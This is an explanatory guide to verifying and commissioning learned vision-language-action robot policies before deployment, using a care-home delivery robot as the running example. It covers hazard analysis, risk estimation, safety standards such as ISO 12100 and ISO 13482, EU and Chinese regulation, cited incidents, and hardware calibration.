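# Verifying and commissioning learned robot policies before they work among people

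## What a learned robot policy is and what commissioning it involves

A learned robot policy is a trained model that takes in observations and outputs actions. The observations are camera images, joint angles and sometimes touch-sensor readings, and an action might be a small forward motion of the gripper. Developers train the model on examples, often recordings of a person steering the robot through a task by remote control, instead of writing rules that link observations to actions. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the recorded actions. Some developers then train the model further by trial and error, with a score for each attempt.

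Many recent policies also accept an instruction in ordinary language. Engineers call a policy that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions a vision-language-action model, or VLA. VLAs are appealing because pretraining on images and text provides general knowledge that robot recordings alone could not supply. That knowledge is limited, however. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it.

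*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into three generations: machines of the 1950s to 1970s that repeated fixed motions with no sensory feedback, machines of the following three decades that reacted to sensors through if-then rules, and robots since the 2010s that learn from experience and generalise beyond their original programming. Learning helps because no programmer could write an if-then rule for every cluttered bedside table, but it also makes it harder to show that a robot is safe to stand next to.

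Suppose a care home wants a robot to hand residents and staff things such as a cup of water, a pair of glasses or a folded towel. The robot has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, several cameras and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts requests such as "take the blue cup to the armchair by the window". Some of the people it serves are frail, some use wheelchairs, and some will forget from one day to the next that the building has a robot.

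### From camera image to moving arm

The policy is one part of a control stack, which also includes the controllers, filters, software and hardware that turn the policy's output into motion.

In one cycle, the care home robot's cameras and joint sensors take measurements. The policy processes these along with the instruction and returns a short sequence of actions, perhaps ten target positions for the gripper covering the next half second. As a function, this is π(o, ℓ) = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H), where π is the policy, o is the latest observation, ℓ is the instruction and H is the number of actions. Other software, called a safety filter, may then check the proposed actions and alter or block some of them. A low-level controller compares each target with the measured joint angles and sets the current in the motors. The arm moves the cup, and the next camera image shows their new positions.

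A typical VLA produces a new sequence roughly five to ten times a second, while the motor controller repeats its comparison hundreds of times a second, often a thousand.

The gap matters because people move. If the policy needs 0.2 seconds to compute, and the robot follows each sequence for 0.2 seconds before the next one replaces it, the last movement in a sequence rests on an image 0.4 seconds old. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 48 centimetres in that time. The fast controller cannot correct for this because it does not sense the room. It accurately drives the arm to a target that was right 0.4 seconds ago. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A robot can hide the delay by moving while its computer works out the next decision, but the designers must then decide when a new observation should override a sequence already under way.

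A failure can therefore start in any layer and look the same from outside. Gao and colleagues use the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been stale, the grasp may have been unsuitable for that cup, or the motion may have come late. A log entry that reads "missed grasp" fits all three. Anyone testing the care-home robot has to test the whole stack and keep records from each layer. Otherwise, they may retrain the policy when the fault is a loose camera bracket.

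### Why nobody can check a policy line by line

An engineer inspecting a fixed program can find a rule such as "when anything comes within half a metre, stop", follow each branch, and test just above and just below the threshold. A VLA's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no single parameter encodes a rule such as "keep clear of faces", so the engineer has no equivalent line to inspect.

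Testing a learned policy on every possible input is impossible. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of distinct images has more than 360,000 digits. A conventional program that reads two 32-bit sensors also has too many possible inputs to test (about 18 quintillion), but inspectors can still check it because it treats huge ranges of inputs alike and they can read in the code where each range begins and ends. A learned policy has no stated ranges, so a good result with one resident in one armchair makes a good result with the next resident likely but does not guarantee it. A patterned sleeve or low sun through the window may be enough to change the output.

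Feedback makes this harder still, because each action changes the room and so changes the next observation. A small error early in a reach can carry the robot into situations that its training examples never covered. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random, so the same image can lead to different movements on different runs. Retraining to correct one fault adjusts parameters that every other task shares, so a fix for dropped towels might change how the robot passes cups. Gao and colleagues therefore treat new weights (the trained parameters) as candidates that need validation before release, and they separate release from activation on any robot.

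Engineers can still check a robot that has a learned policy. They can inspect the motor controller, the speed limits and the emergency-stop circuit with conventional methods. To check the policy's behaviour, they run the robot many times under known conditions and count what happens. The results are statistical, so they have a margin of error, and they apply only to conditions like those in the test.

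### Commissioning, development testing and benchmarking

Commissioning is the work of setting up, checking and accepting a particular robot at a particular site before normal operation. It concerns this arm with this gripper, these weights, this software version, this corridor and these residents, and it ends with a decision to accept the robot, reject it or restrict what it may do.

In development testing, a developer's engineers test a policy to improve it. They welcome failures because these show what training data to collect next, and the policy may change every week. Benchmarking compares models on a common set of tasks, often in simulation or on a laboratory robot, and yields a score or a ranking. Both kinds of testing help a buyer choose, but a care home can't learn from either whether the robot in its lounge will stop in time, because neither was done with that robot or in that lounge.

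Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, runs its machines on a VLA named Helix. According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), the company said in September 2026 that version 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%, across 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had not trained. This result is informative for development because the homes were new to the model, but it is weak evidence for a decision about a single home. There were only 14 trials per home on average, and the overall rate could include one home where nearly everything worked and another where nearly everything failed. The company also ran the trials itself, and Modern Robotics notes that nobody has independently tested its home demonstrations.

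Yang and colleagues describe a life cycle that runs from research and design through data collection, model development, integration and evaluation to deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. Commissioning falls between evaluation and deployment, so problems from the earlier stages carry over into it. For example, if the training recordings for a care home robot include no one in a wheelchair, that gap will show up in the care home, and it should show up during a trial, before regular use.

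### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right for the use. A robot can pass one and fail the other.

The specification for handing over a cup of tea might require the gripper to let go when the recipient pulls with a force of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. To verify this, a technician hooks a force gauge to the cup, pulls fifty times and records the force at each release. Even if every release falls within tolerance, the requirement itself may be wrong. A resident with very weak hands may never reach 5 newtons, so the gripper won't release the cup. A resident with a tremor may reach it by accident before she has hold of the handle, and the tea will spill in her lap. Repeating the gauge test would not reveal either problem. Finding them takes someone who knows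 the residents, and then trials with people, or realistic stand-ins for them, whose hands behave as the residents' do.

Learned policies often arrive with no specification to verify against. A training objective such as "produce actions like the ones in these recordings" includes no speed limit near a person and no rule about hot drinks. The commissioning team has to write those requirements itself, usually for the control stack as a whole, because a limit on arm speed makes sense whatever the policy outputs.

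Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation" in a narrower sense, to mean checking a model during development against data held back from training. A good score shows that the model fits examples similar to its training examples, but not whether a care home should want the behavior in those examples.

### Task success and safety

A safe failure is one in which the robot fails at its task but harms no one. For example, the care-home robot reaches for a cup, misses, draws back its arm, stops and calls a member of staff. The resident waits a few minutes longer for her water.

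A learned policy can also complete its task unsafely. A robot might deliver a cup to the right person without spilling, but swing its forearm past her face at twice the permitted speed and miss her only because she happened not to lean forward. A score sheet that records only whether the cup was delivered would count this as a good run.

Task successes and safety violations therefore need separate counts. A safety violation is an event in a trial that breaks a safety limit fixed in advance, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, a robot might attempt 100 deliveries, of which 90 reach the resident. In four of those 90, the arm breaks the speed limit near a person, and in one of the ten failures, the robot drops a cup on somebody's foot. The success rate is 90% and the violation rate is 5%, and neither can be calculated from the other. The 237 completed trials that Figure reported are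 a count of successes. Modern Robotics describes the remainder as attempts in which the robot "failed or stalled", but a robot that fails while holding a pan can be much more dangerous to a person in the room than one that stalls.

A low violation rate can also mislead on its own, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock breaks no limits. Gao and colleagues distinguish safety, which they define as keeping risks within stated limits, from robustness, efficiency and autonomy, and they warn that these can conflict. Reducing human interventions may save money, for example, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety. Evaluators therefore need a separate count of interventions, meaning human takeovers or automatic protective actions that interrupt the policy, because a run that ended well when a nurse caught the arm doesn't show that the robot can work without the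 nurse.

### The phases in order

Commissioning a robot with a learned policy involves six phases. Each answers a question that the others leave open.

| Phase | Question it answers | Kind of evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | What could hurt someone here, and which rules apply? | A list of hazards, with stated limits on tasks, places and people |
| Calibration | Do the sensors and joints measure and move as the software assumes? | Measured errors in position, force and timing |
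| Protective functions | Does the robot stop or hold back when the policy's output is wrong? | Results of tests with deliberate faults; stopping times and distances |
| Simulation | Where does the policy fail, across far more situations than anyone could stage? | Failure counts from simulated runs, with a check against the real robot |
| Physical trials | How often does the real robot fail or break a safety limit under realistic conditions? | Counts of successes, violations and interventions, with margins of error |
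| Staged introduction | Does the earlier evidence hold up among actual residents and staff? | Records of supervised operation and incidents, judged against criteria fixed in advance |

Calibration comes before the tests of protective functions because a stopping distance means little if the sensor that triggers the stop is off by 10 centimetres. Those tests come before physical trials because the trials put at least the testers within reach of the arm. Simulation also comes before physical trials because simulated collisions hurt nobody and simulation shows which situations are worth testing on the real machine, where time is expensive.

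In practice, teams often have to return to earlier stages. If a physical trial shows that residents grab the robot's arm for support when they stand up, the team has found a hazard that the analysis missed, and it returns to the first row of the table. A heavier gripper changes the calibration, the stopping distance and the force of any contact, so most of the measurements need repeating. New policy weights don't affect the calibration, but the results from simulation and physical trials were obtained with the old weights, so the team has to show which of them still apply. Release gates, the criteria a robot must meet before it moves to the next stage, have to allow for this, because a robot that passed a gate with its old weights would not necessarily pass it with the new ones.

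Yang and colleagues give a reason to take the loops seriously. A mistake in one part of a system alters the inputs of the next, where it may lead to a worse mistake. They cite an autonomous taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian along a street. The perception software misclassified the situation, so the planning software began to pull over when it should have kept the car still. Pulling over is normally the cautious thing to do, so a team that checked the manoeuvre on its own, with correct perception, could have found nothing wrong with it.

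### Two cases from humanoid robots

In July 2025 an H1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, lost control during testing and damaged equipment. Yang and colleagues, who cite the incident, say only that reports attributed it to a malfunction during operation. A malfunction could be a broken joint sensor, a software fault or a policy output unlike anything in training, and each of these would send a team back to a different phase. A single incident also can't show how often such robots lose control. It does show that testing can be dangerous, so the protective functions have to work before the physical trials begin.

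The other case consists of allegations in a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that the company fired him abruptly, days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had set aside several of his proposals for reducing risk in its hurry to bring a humanoid to market.

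According to Yang and colleagues, Gruendel alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than double the force needed to fracture an adult skull. A longer summary of the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, reports that impact tests on the Figure 02 model gave results more than twenty times the human pain threshold. It gives these results only as ratios, without forces in newtons or a description of the test rig, so an outsider cannot compare them with published limits. The same summary relays a claim that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee.

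Other allegations bear more directly on commissioning. Gruendel says that when he joined in the autumn of 2024 he found no adequate safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment; that the robots lacked reliable sensing of people nearby; that the company dropped a certification for the emergency stop; and that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. If these claims are true, the gaps lie in the first and third rows of the table, and a better policy would not close them. How hard an arm can hit depends on its motors, its moving mass and the limits built into the stack, whichever version of Helix is running. The policy does greatly affect how often the arm hits someone, but the force figures do not measure that.

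A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods that it would "thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel points to a raise and a favourable review in the weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025, and says the company attributed it at the time to a change in business direction. In a LinkedIn post that June about the robot's battery, however, he had praised the company's "safety-forward approach". He is seeking damages and, Notebookcheck reports, a jury trial. According to Modern Robotics, none of his claims had reached a jury trial as of early December 2026.

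## Operating domain, hazards and the rules a robot must satisfy

A robot's operating domain is the stated set of tasks, places, people and conditions for which the team assesses it. Developers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. In a care home, the team has to write it down before anyone can list what might hurt a resident. Yang and colleagues place this work in research and design, when developers set operational boundaries and safety constraints. A care home that buys a finished robot still has to write its own version, usually a narrower one, because the manufacturer designed the robot for care homes in general and has not seen this one.

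### An operating domain for the care home

A first version might look like this.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Handing over and collecting lidded cups, glasses and folded towels of up to 500 grams; drinks no hotter than 45 °C | Medicines, knives, hot drinks, steadying or lifting a person |
| Places | Ground-floor lounge and the corridor beside it | Bedrooms, bathrooms, kitchen, lifts, stairs |
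| People | Seated residents and staff as recipients; any adult as a passer-by | Children; people lying down |
| Conditions | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., normal lighting, dry and level floor, a trained member of staff within call | Wet floors, fire alarms, power cuts, building work |

Each boundary needs a person or a device to enforce it. A light sensor can stop the robot in a dark room, and a map can keep it out of the kitchen. The robot may not be able to tell a tall twelve-year-old from a short adult, so staff would have to dock it when grandchildren visit. If no person or device can enforce a boundary, the team should assume that the robot will cross it and assess the consequences.

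The same goes for misuse that the team can reasonably foresee. The table puts steadying a person outside the domain, which means only that the robot isn't guaranteed to hold anyone up. The hazard stays on the list because a resident getting up from an armchair will grab whatever is in front of her.

Medicines are outside the domain partly because a robot sold to manage someone's treatment may count as a medical device under the law, and the main safety standard for service robots does not cover medical devices.

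### Finding the hazards

The general method comes from ISO 12100, a machinery safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The designer sets out the machine's limits, identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer reduces the risk and repeats the process.

A hazard is a possible source of harm to a person, distinct from the hazardous event and the harm itself. A robot's moving forearm is a hazard, the forearm entering the space where a resident's head is would be a hazardous event, and a broken cheekbone is the harm. The hazard may be there all day without the event happening.

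To find hazards, the team can break one delivery into steps (leave the dock, cross the lounge, pick up the cup, approach the chair, hand over, withdraw) and consider everyone who could be near the robot at each step, including the cleaner and the technician who changes the battery. They can then use a published checklist to find hazards they missed. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the service-robot standard ISO 13482, has clauses on batteries, start-up, the robot's shape, noise, mental stress, loss of stability while carrying a load, collisions, navigation errors and autonomous decisions. It also has a clause on people's awareness of the robot, which matters a good deal when some residents forget that the building has a robot.

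Several of these hazards don't involve the arm. People can trip over a robot that has stopped safely in a dim corridor, and a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire alarm blocks the way out. A quiet robot that appears beside a dozing resident may startle him into standing up too fast.

### Estimating the risk

Risk depends on how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. ISO 12100 breaks the probability down into how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether they could avoid or limit the harm.

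Suppose a robot makes 60 handovers a day to seated residents, and that in one handover out of 2,000 its forearm swings through the space where the resident's head is. Suppose also that frail residents fail to move away in time in 80% of those cases. The expected number of contacts is 60 × 1/2,000 × 0.8 = 0.024 a day, or about nine a year. If the robot ran the same policy but handed objects to nurses, who failed to move away in time in 20% of those cases, it would hit someone about twice a year.

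A high reliability figure can mislead because it leaves out exposure. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. Most of those mistakes may happen in an empty corridor, so the team needs to know how many happen within reach of a person.

### The screening formula

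With a long list of hazards, a team needs some way to decide which to deal with first. A common screening formula is

R(h) = Pr(h) × L(h)

where h is a hazard, Pr(h) is the probability that it causes harm over a stated unit of use, L(h) is the loss if it does, and R(h) is the expected loss. The unit of use might be one handover, and the loss might be the number of days for which the injured person is in pain or can't move about normally.

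For the forearm, Pr(h) is 1/2,000 × 0.8 = 0.0004 per handover. If the typical result is a bruise that hurts for three days, R(h) is 0.0012 days per handover. A resident might also trip over the base and break a hip. If that happens once in 200,000 handovers, about once in nine years at this home, and she loses 200 days to the injury, R(h) is 0.001 days per handover. The two risks are almost equal by this formula, but few people would regard nine bruises a year and one broken hip a decade as interchangeable. A team that uses the formula should therefore also set a separate limit on the probability of severe harm. Before any trials, the probabilities are guesses, and if either could be wrong by a factor of ten, the team cannot use the formula to tell which hazard is worse.

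Many teams have no probabilities, so they rank hazards by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. The forearm might get 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a total of 8, and the trip 2 and 5, for a total of 10, so the trip ranks first. But the 1-to-5 scores are ordinal, which means they show the order of the classes but not the distances between them. The team could have labelled the five severity classes 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 without changing their order. The forearm would then score 16 and the trip 14, so the forearm would rank first.

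A score calculated from arbitrary labels cannot be a probability or an expected loss, so a score of 10 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 5, and adding the scores of twenty hazards is meaningless. Ranks are still useful if the team treats the grid as a lookup table and decides in advance what each combination requires, such as "redesign before any trial with people". They also work if each step stands for a fixed multiple. If each rank means ten times more than the one below, the team should add the ranks, because they act as exponents and adding exponents multiplies the quantities.

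### Reducing the risk, in order

The designer first tries to remove the hazard or make it less harmful (inherently safe design), then adds protective devices (safeguarding), and only then relies on warnings and instructions (information for use). ISO's 2024 draft follows this order for most hazards, then adds verification and validation.

For the forearm, design might mean a lighter, padded arm, mounted low enough that the elbow passes below a seated person's chin. Protection might mean a sensor that stops the arm when someone leans in. Information might mean teaching staff to place a side table between the robot and the chair. Measures that depend on less going right come first. A light arm stays light even if every sensor fails, whereas a protective stop needs a working sensor and a working brake. An instruction needs someone to remember it, and a resident with dementia may forget it within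 five minutes.

Each safety measure can create new hazards. A sudden stop can throw tea out of a cup, and thick padding can hide a gap where a finger could get pinched. The team therefore has to estimate the risks again after every change.

Training the policy to stay away from faces fits awkwardly into this scheme. It may well make the hazardous event less likely, and a developer should do it. But the hazard remains, since the motors can still drive the arm into a face, and nobody can count the training as a protective device without evidence of how often it fails. A standard sets how reliable a safety function must be, based on severity, probability and the chance of avoidance.

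### Harm when nothing has broken

A fault occurs when a part stops doing what its designers intended, such as when a camera cable comes loose, a joint sensor drifts or software crashes. Functional safety is the discipline of dealing with faults. Engineers estimate how often parts fail, add self-tests and backup parts, and make sure that a failure stops the robot.

A robot can also hurt someone while every part works as designed. Suppose the care home's person detector learned from images of people standing and sitting, and one resident is curled up in an armchair under a blanket. The detector labels her a cushion, and the arm reaches across her to the table. A self-test would find no fault, because the camera is clean, the software is running and the network is computing what its weights specify.

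Car engineers call preventing such harm "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Their standard for it, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from the limits of a function as designed and from foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers deal with known hazardous situations by improving the function or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones through analysis and testing until they can argue that few remain. The San Francisco taxi that misread the scene and dragged a pedestrian seems to fit here, since Yang and colleagues mention no broken part. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but robot teams can borrow its method.

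One reason learned perception makes this kind of hazard central is that it fails more often. A decent industrial sensor might fail once in many years, while a learned detector that misses one person in a thousand would be good by image-recognition standards. At 60 approaches a day, that detector would miss someone about every 17 days.

Misses also tend to cluster on particular residents. If the overall rate is one in a thousand but every miss involves the woman under the blanket, who receives three of the 60 deliveries, the rate for her is one in fifty. A test with a thousand staff volunteers, all upright and without blankets, might find no misses.

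Duplication, the usual remedy for faults, also helps much less here. A second camera protects well against a broken one because two cameras rarely fail at the same time. But if both feed the same network, or two networks trained on the same images, both channels will probably make the same mistake and classify a person as a cushion. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any object, person or not, is a better second check because it fails in different situations. The service-robot draft's references include a technical specification on safety-related sensors for protecting people, alongside the more familiar standards on control-system faults.

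### What the rules cover and what force they have

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires them. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission has formally referenced), its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The manufacturer can choose another route, but must then prove that the product meets those requirements.

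| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Latest status | Covers the care-home robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | All machinery | Published in 2010 | Yes |
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their integration | New editions published in 2025 | No |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; other service robots too under the revision | 2014 edition in use; revision in final approval and unpublished in September 2026 | Yes |
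| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026; still unpublished in September | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold or put into service in the EU | Law; applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, in the EU |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Humanoid robots | Published; in force from 1 April 2027 | Probably not |
| China's nine mandatory humanoid standards | Humanoid robots | Proposed projects; comments until 9 December 2026 | Probably not |

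ISO divides machinery safety standards into three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, are general, type-B standards cover a single aspect or device, such as emergency stops, and type-C standards cover a particular kind of machine. A type-C standard takes precedence where it deviates from the others, so a care home needs to know which one fits its robot.

ISO 10218, the most developed safety standard, does not cover robots in care homes. It took nearly eight years to revise, and the 2025 edition is its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who build a robot into a workplace. The new edition also includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document. ISO's *Robotics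 — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers commissioning, but it excludes service robots, healthcare, household products, the added hazards of a mobile platform, and any place open to the public or to adults who do not work there. A care home can use its methods but cannot claim that the robot conforms to the standard.

ISO 13482 does fit, because it covers "mobile servant robots", which move around and do tasks such as fetching and carrying objects. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), also covers physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It has requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for use. It is dated, since in 2014 nobody sold a robot that turned camera images and spoken requests directly into arm movements.

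The replacement standard has been slow to arrive. National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* entered formal approval as a final draft on 24 July 2025. It was still unpublished in September, when a guide for Robot Magazine covered the relevant ISO texts, as summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The 2024 draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds others on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. Manufacturers and suppliers have to meet its requirements, so a care home cannot meet them on the maker's behalf. ISO also publishes application guidelines with worked examples for readers with little experience of risk assessment.

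Robots that have to balance may fall over when their power is cut, a problem that a wheeled base mostly avoids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, covers legged and other balancing machines in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Its backers argued in their proposal to ISO that no existing standard covered such robots. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 leaves out the industrial environment. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was at the working-draft stage in April 2026, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots.

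### European law

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. From then, a machine must meet the regulation's health and safety requirements before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The manufacturer must assess the risks, compile technical documentation and declare that the machine conforms. These duties can also fall on someone who later alters the machine, physically or digitally, if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it raises the risk enough to need new protection. A care home that retrained a robot's policy on its own recordings would have to consider whether it had taken on these duties.

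The Regulation also covers software that works as a safety component, as IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes. For safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body. In the care-home robot, the VLA that moves the cup performs no safety function, but a learned person detector that triggers the protective stop would, so this requirement could apply to it. It is still debatable whether a network with frozen weights is self-evolving. A manufacturer could avoid the question by using a conventional laser scanner to trigger the stop.

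Until 27 July 2026, a machine with an AI safety component fell under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then stopped the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to the text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may show conformity using those written for the AI Act. The general safety requirements apply throughout, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational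 risks.

Critics regard this as a retreat. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that an AI failure in a machine can kill, so robust requirements are more than an administrative burden. The European consumer organisation BEUC warns that the future acts could undermine existing safeguards, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, while the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption. The dispute is mostly about what the Commission will write and less about timing, because the AI Act's rules for AI built into products will not apply until 2 August 2028 either, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. A robot that enters a European care home in spring 2027 will therefore have to meet general machinery law without detailed legal requirements for its learned components.

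### China's standards for humanoids

China has moved faster to set numerical requirements. Its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. One covers general provisions, four cover perception, planning, motion control and manipulation, and one specifies a simulation test platform. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) explains them with the example of a humanoid picking up a cup of water and handing it to a seated person two metres away, a task much like the care-home robot's.

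The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. When grasping with one arm, a robot should succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and at least 85% with soft or fragile ones. It must update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and compute whole-body motion within 20 milliseconds.

These figures mostly measure competence. A robot that barely met the grasping figure would fumble about six of the care home's 60 daily deliveries, and the figure does not distinguish a cup left on the table from one dropped on someone's foot. The timing limits concern the robot's own body, so a robot could meet them without detecting a person. E Lei, who led standards work at the institution that headed drafting of the motion-control part, calls the figures a minimum and describes the standards as early guidance for a young industry.

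Mandatory rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced plans for nine compulsory standards, including one on the ethical design of humanoids and others covering electrical and mechanical safety (Zhou and Zhang, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua, 2026). The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also ban designs that induce emotional dependence. The proposal to write these standards is open for comment until 9 December, so manufacturers have no mandatory limits to test against yet. A draft guideline from August proposes at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

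### A humanoid in a family home

Suppose a two-legged humanoid tidies a flat with a toddler, a seven-year-old and a grandmother who uses a walking frame. A leg movement that would bruise an adult's thigh can reach a small child's chest. After watching footage of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, Ulanoff (2026) argued in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* that people should reconsider bringing such early robots into their homes.

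The industrial standards do not apply because they exclude homes. The draft on balancing robots excludes them too, even though a humanoid that falls when it loses power is more dangerous next to a toddler than next to a trained worker. ISO 13482 applies, currently in its 2014 edition, and so does the Machinery Regulation if the flat is in the EU. According to Le Fil Robotique, a robot's use determines which standards apply, so the same humanoid can be subject to different standards in a factory and in a living room.

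The operating domain is a bigger problem than the list of standards. Care home staff can dock the robot when children arrive. Children live in the flat, however, so a parent would have to keep them apart from the robot, and a tired parent may not do this reliably.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the coming revision of ISO 13482 does not adequately address hazards that arise between robot and person. Each influences the other, he says, so safety depends on how they interact and cannot be a fixed property of the machine. Suppose a robot slows down as a grandmother approaches. She takes this as an invitation to pass and steps forward, the robot replans, and she stops short and loses her balance, even though the robot never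 touched her or broke a speed limit. Lee says that the standard acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for those that arise from interaction. He does not think narrowing the operating domain would solve the problem, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home.

He also asks whose gait the standard treats as normal. He says the groups writing the standard do not systematically represent older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots.

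According to the introduction to ISO's 2024 draft, hazards and risk levels differ from robot to robot and with how people install and use each one. Protective measures may therefore differ from those specified, and where they do, a risk assessment has to determine what is needed. By the standards writers' reasoning, one set of numbers for every home would be too strict for some robots and too lax for others. The draft does include a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, an example of a braking-distance test, and verification clauses for most hazards, including autonomous decisions. That is more than IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview suggests when it states that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods.

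Lee's narrower complaint still holds. The draft relies on older standards for how fast people approach a machine and how large their bodies are. A footnote tells users to consider whether those figures suit elderly people and children, but supplies no others. Standards writers elsewhere seem to accept that humanoids need more work, as the IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has a chapter on the unique risks humanoids bring. Research offers limited help so far. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of safety standards lags behind the technology, with most of the research on physical safety and less on standardisation.

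Lee's remedy still produces an operating domain, only a much larger one. He wants engineers to ask which human states a robot engages with and whether it stays safe across the full range of them, but no finite set of trials covers every state of a toddler, so somebody has to decide which states to test. That gives the standards writers a fair reason to leave the details to a risk assessment for each product. This disadvantages the family, who may never see the assessment and have no agreed figures to compare it with. The care home's manager, by contrast, can demand the assessment before signing a contract and can ask residents to help with the hazard list, since some of them will know which neighbour grabs at things when she stands up.

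## Calibrating the hardware and measuring the real robot

To calibrate a sensor or actuator, a technician compares it with a trusted reference and corrects the difference. If a joint sensor reads 30.0 degrees when the reference reads 30.4, the software adds 0.4 degrees to later readings. System identification means estimating the properties that determine how the actual machine moves: the masses of its links, the friction in its joints, how quickly its motors respond and how long it takes to turn an image into a movement. The controller and the safety filter use these estimates, as does any simulator that has to match the robot.

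Neither activity verifies that the robot is safe. A perfectly calibrated arm will follow a bad command into a resident's face with great accuracy.

The procedures below come in a fixed order because most of them depend on the results of earlier ones. Camera-to-arm calibration, for example, needs correct joint angles and a correct lens model.

### Joint offsets and arm geometry

The controller calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles and the lengths of the links. A joint offset is a constant error in a joint's zero position. With an arm 80 centimetres long, an offset of half a degree at the shoulder puts the gripper 7 millimetres from its calculated position.

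To find the offsets, a technician moves the arm through many poses and measures the actual position of its tip. A program then searches for the offsets and lengths that best reproduce the measurements. *Physically Constrained Kinematic Calibration for High-Precision Robotic Needle Guidance* (Gollapudi, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a six-joint medical arm, using a laser tracker that follows a reflector on the arm's tip. The model had 19 unknowns: seven lengths, six joint offsets, and six numbers for the tracker's position and orientation relative to the arm. The researchers capped the corrections at 3 millimetres and 2 degrees to prevent the search from compensating for looseness in the gears with an implausible geometry.

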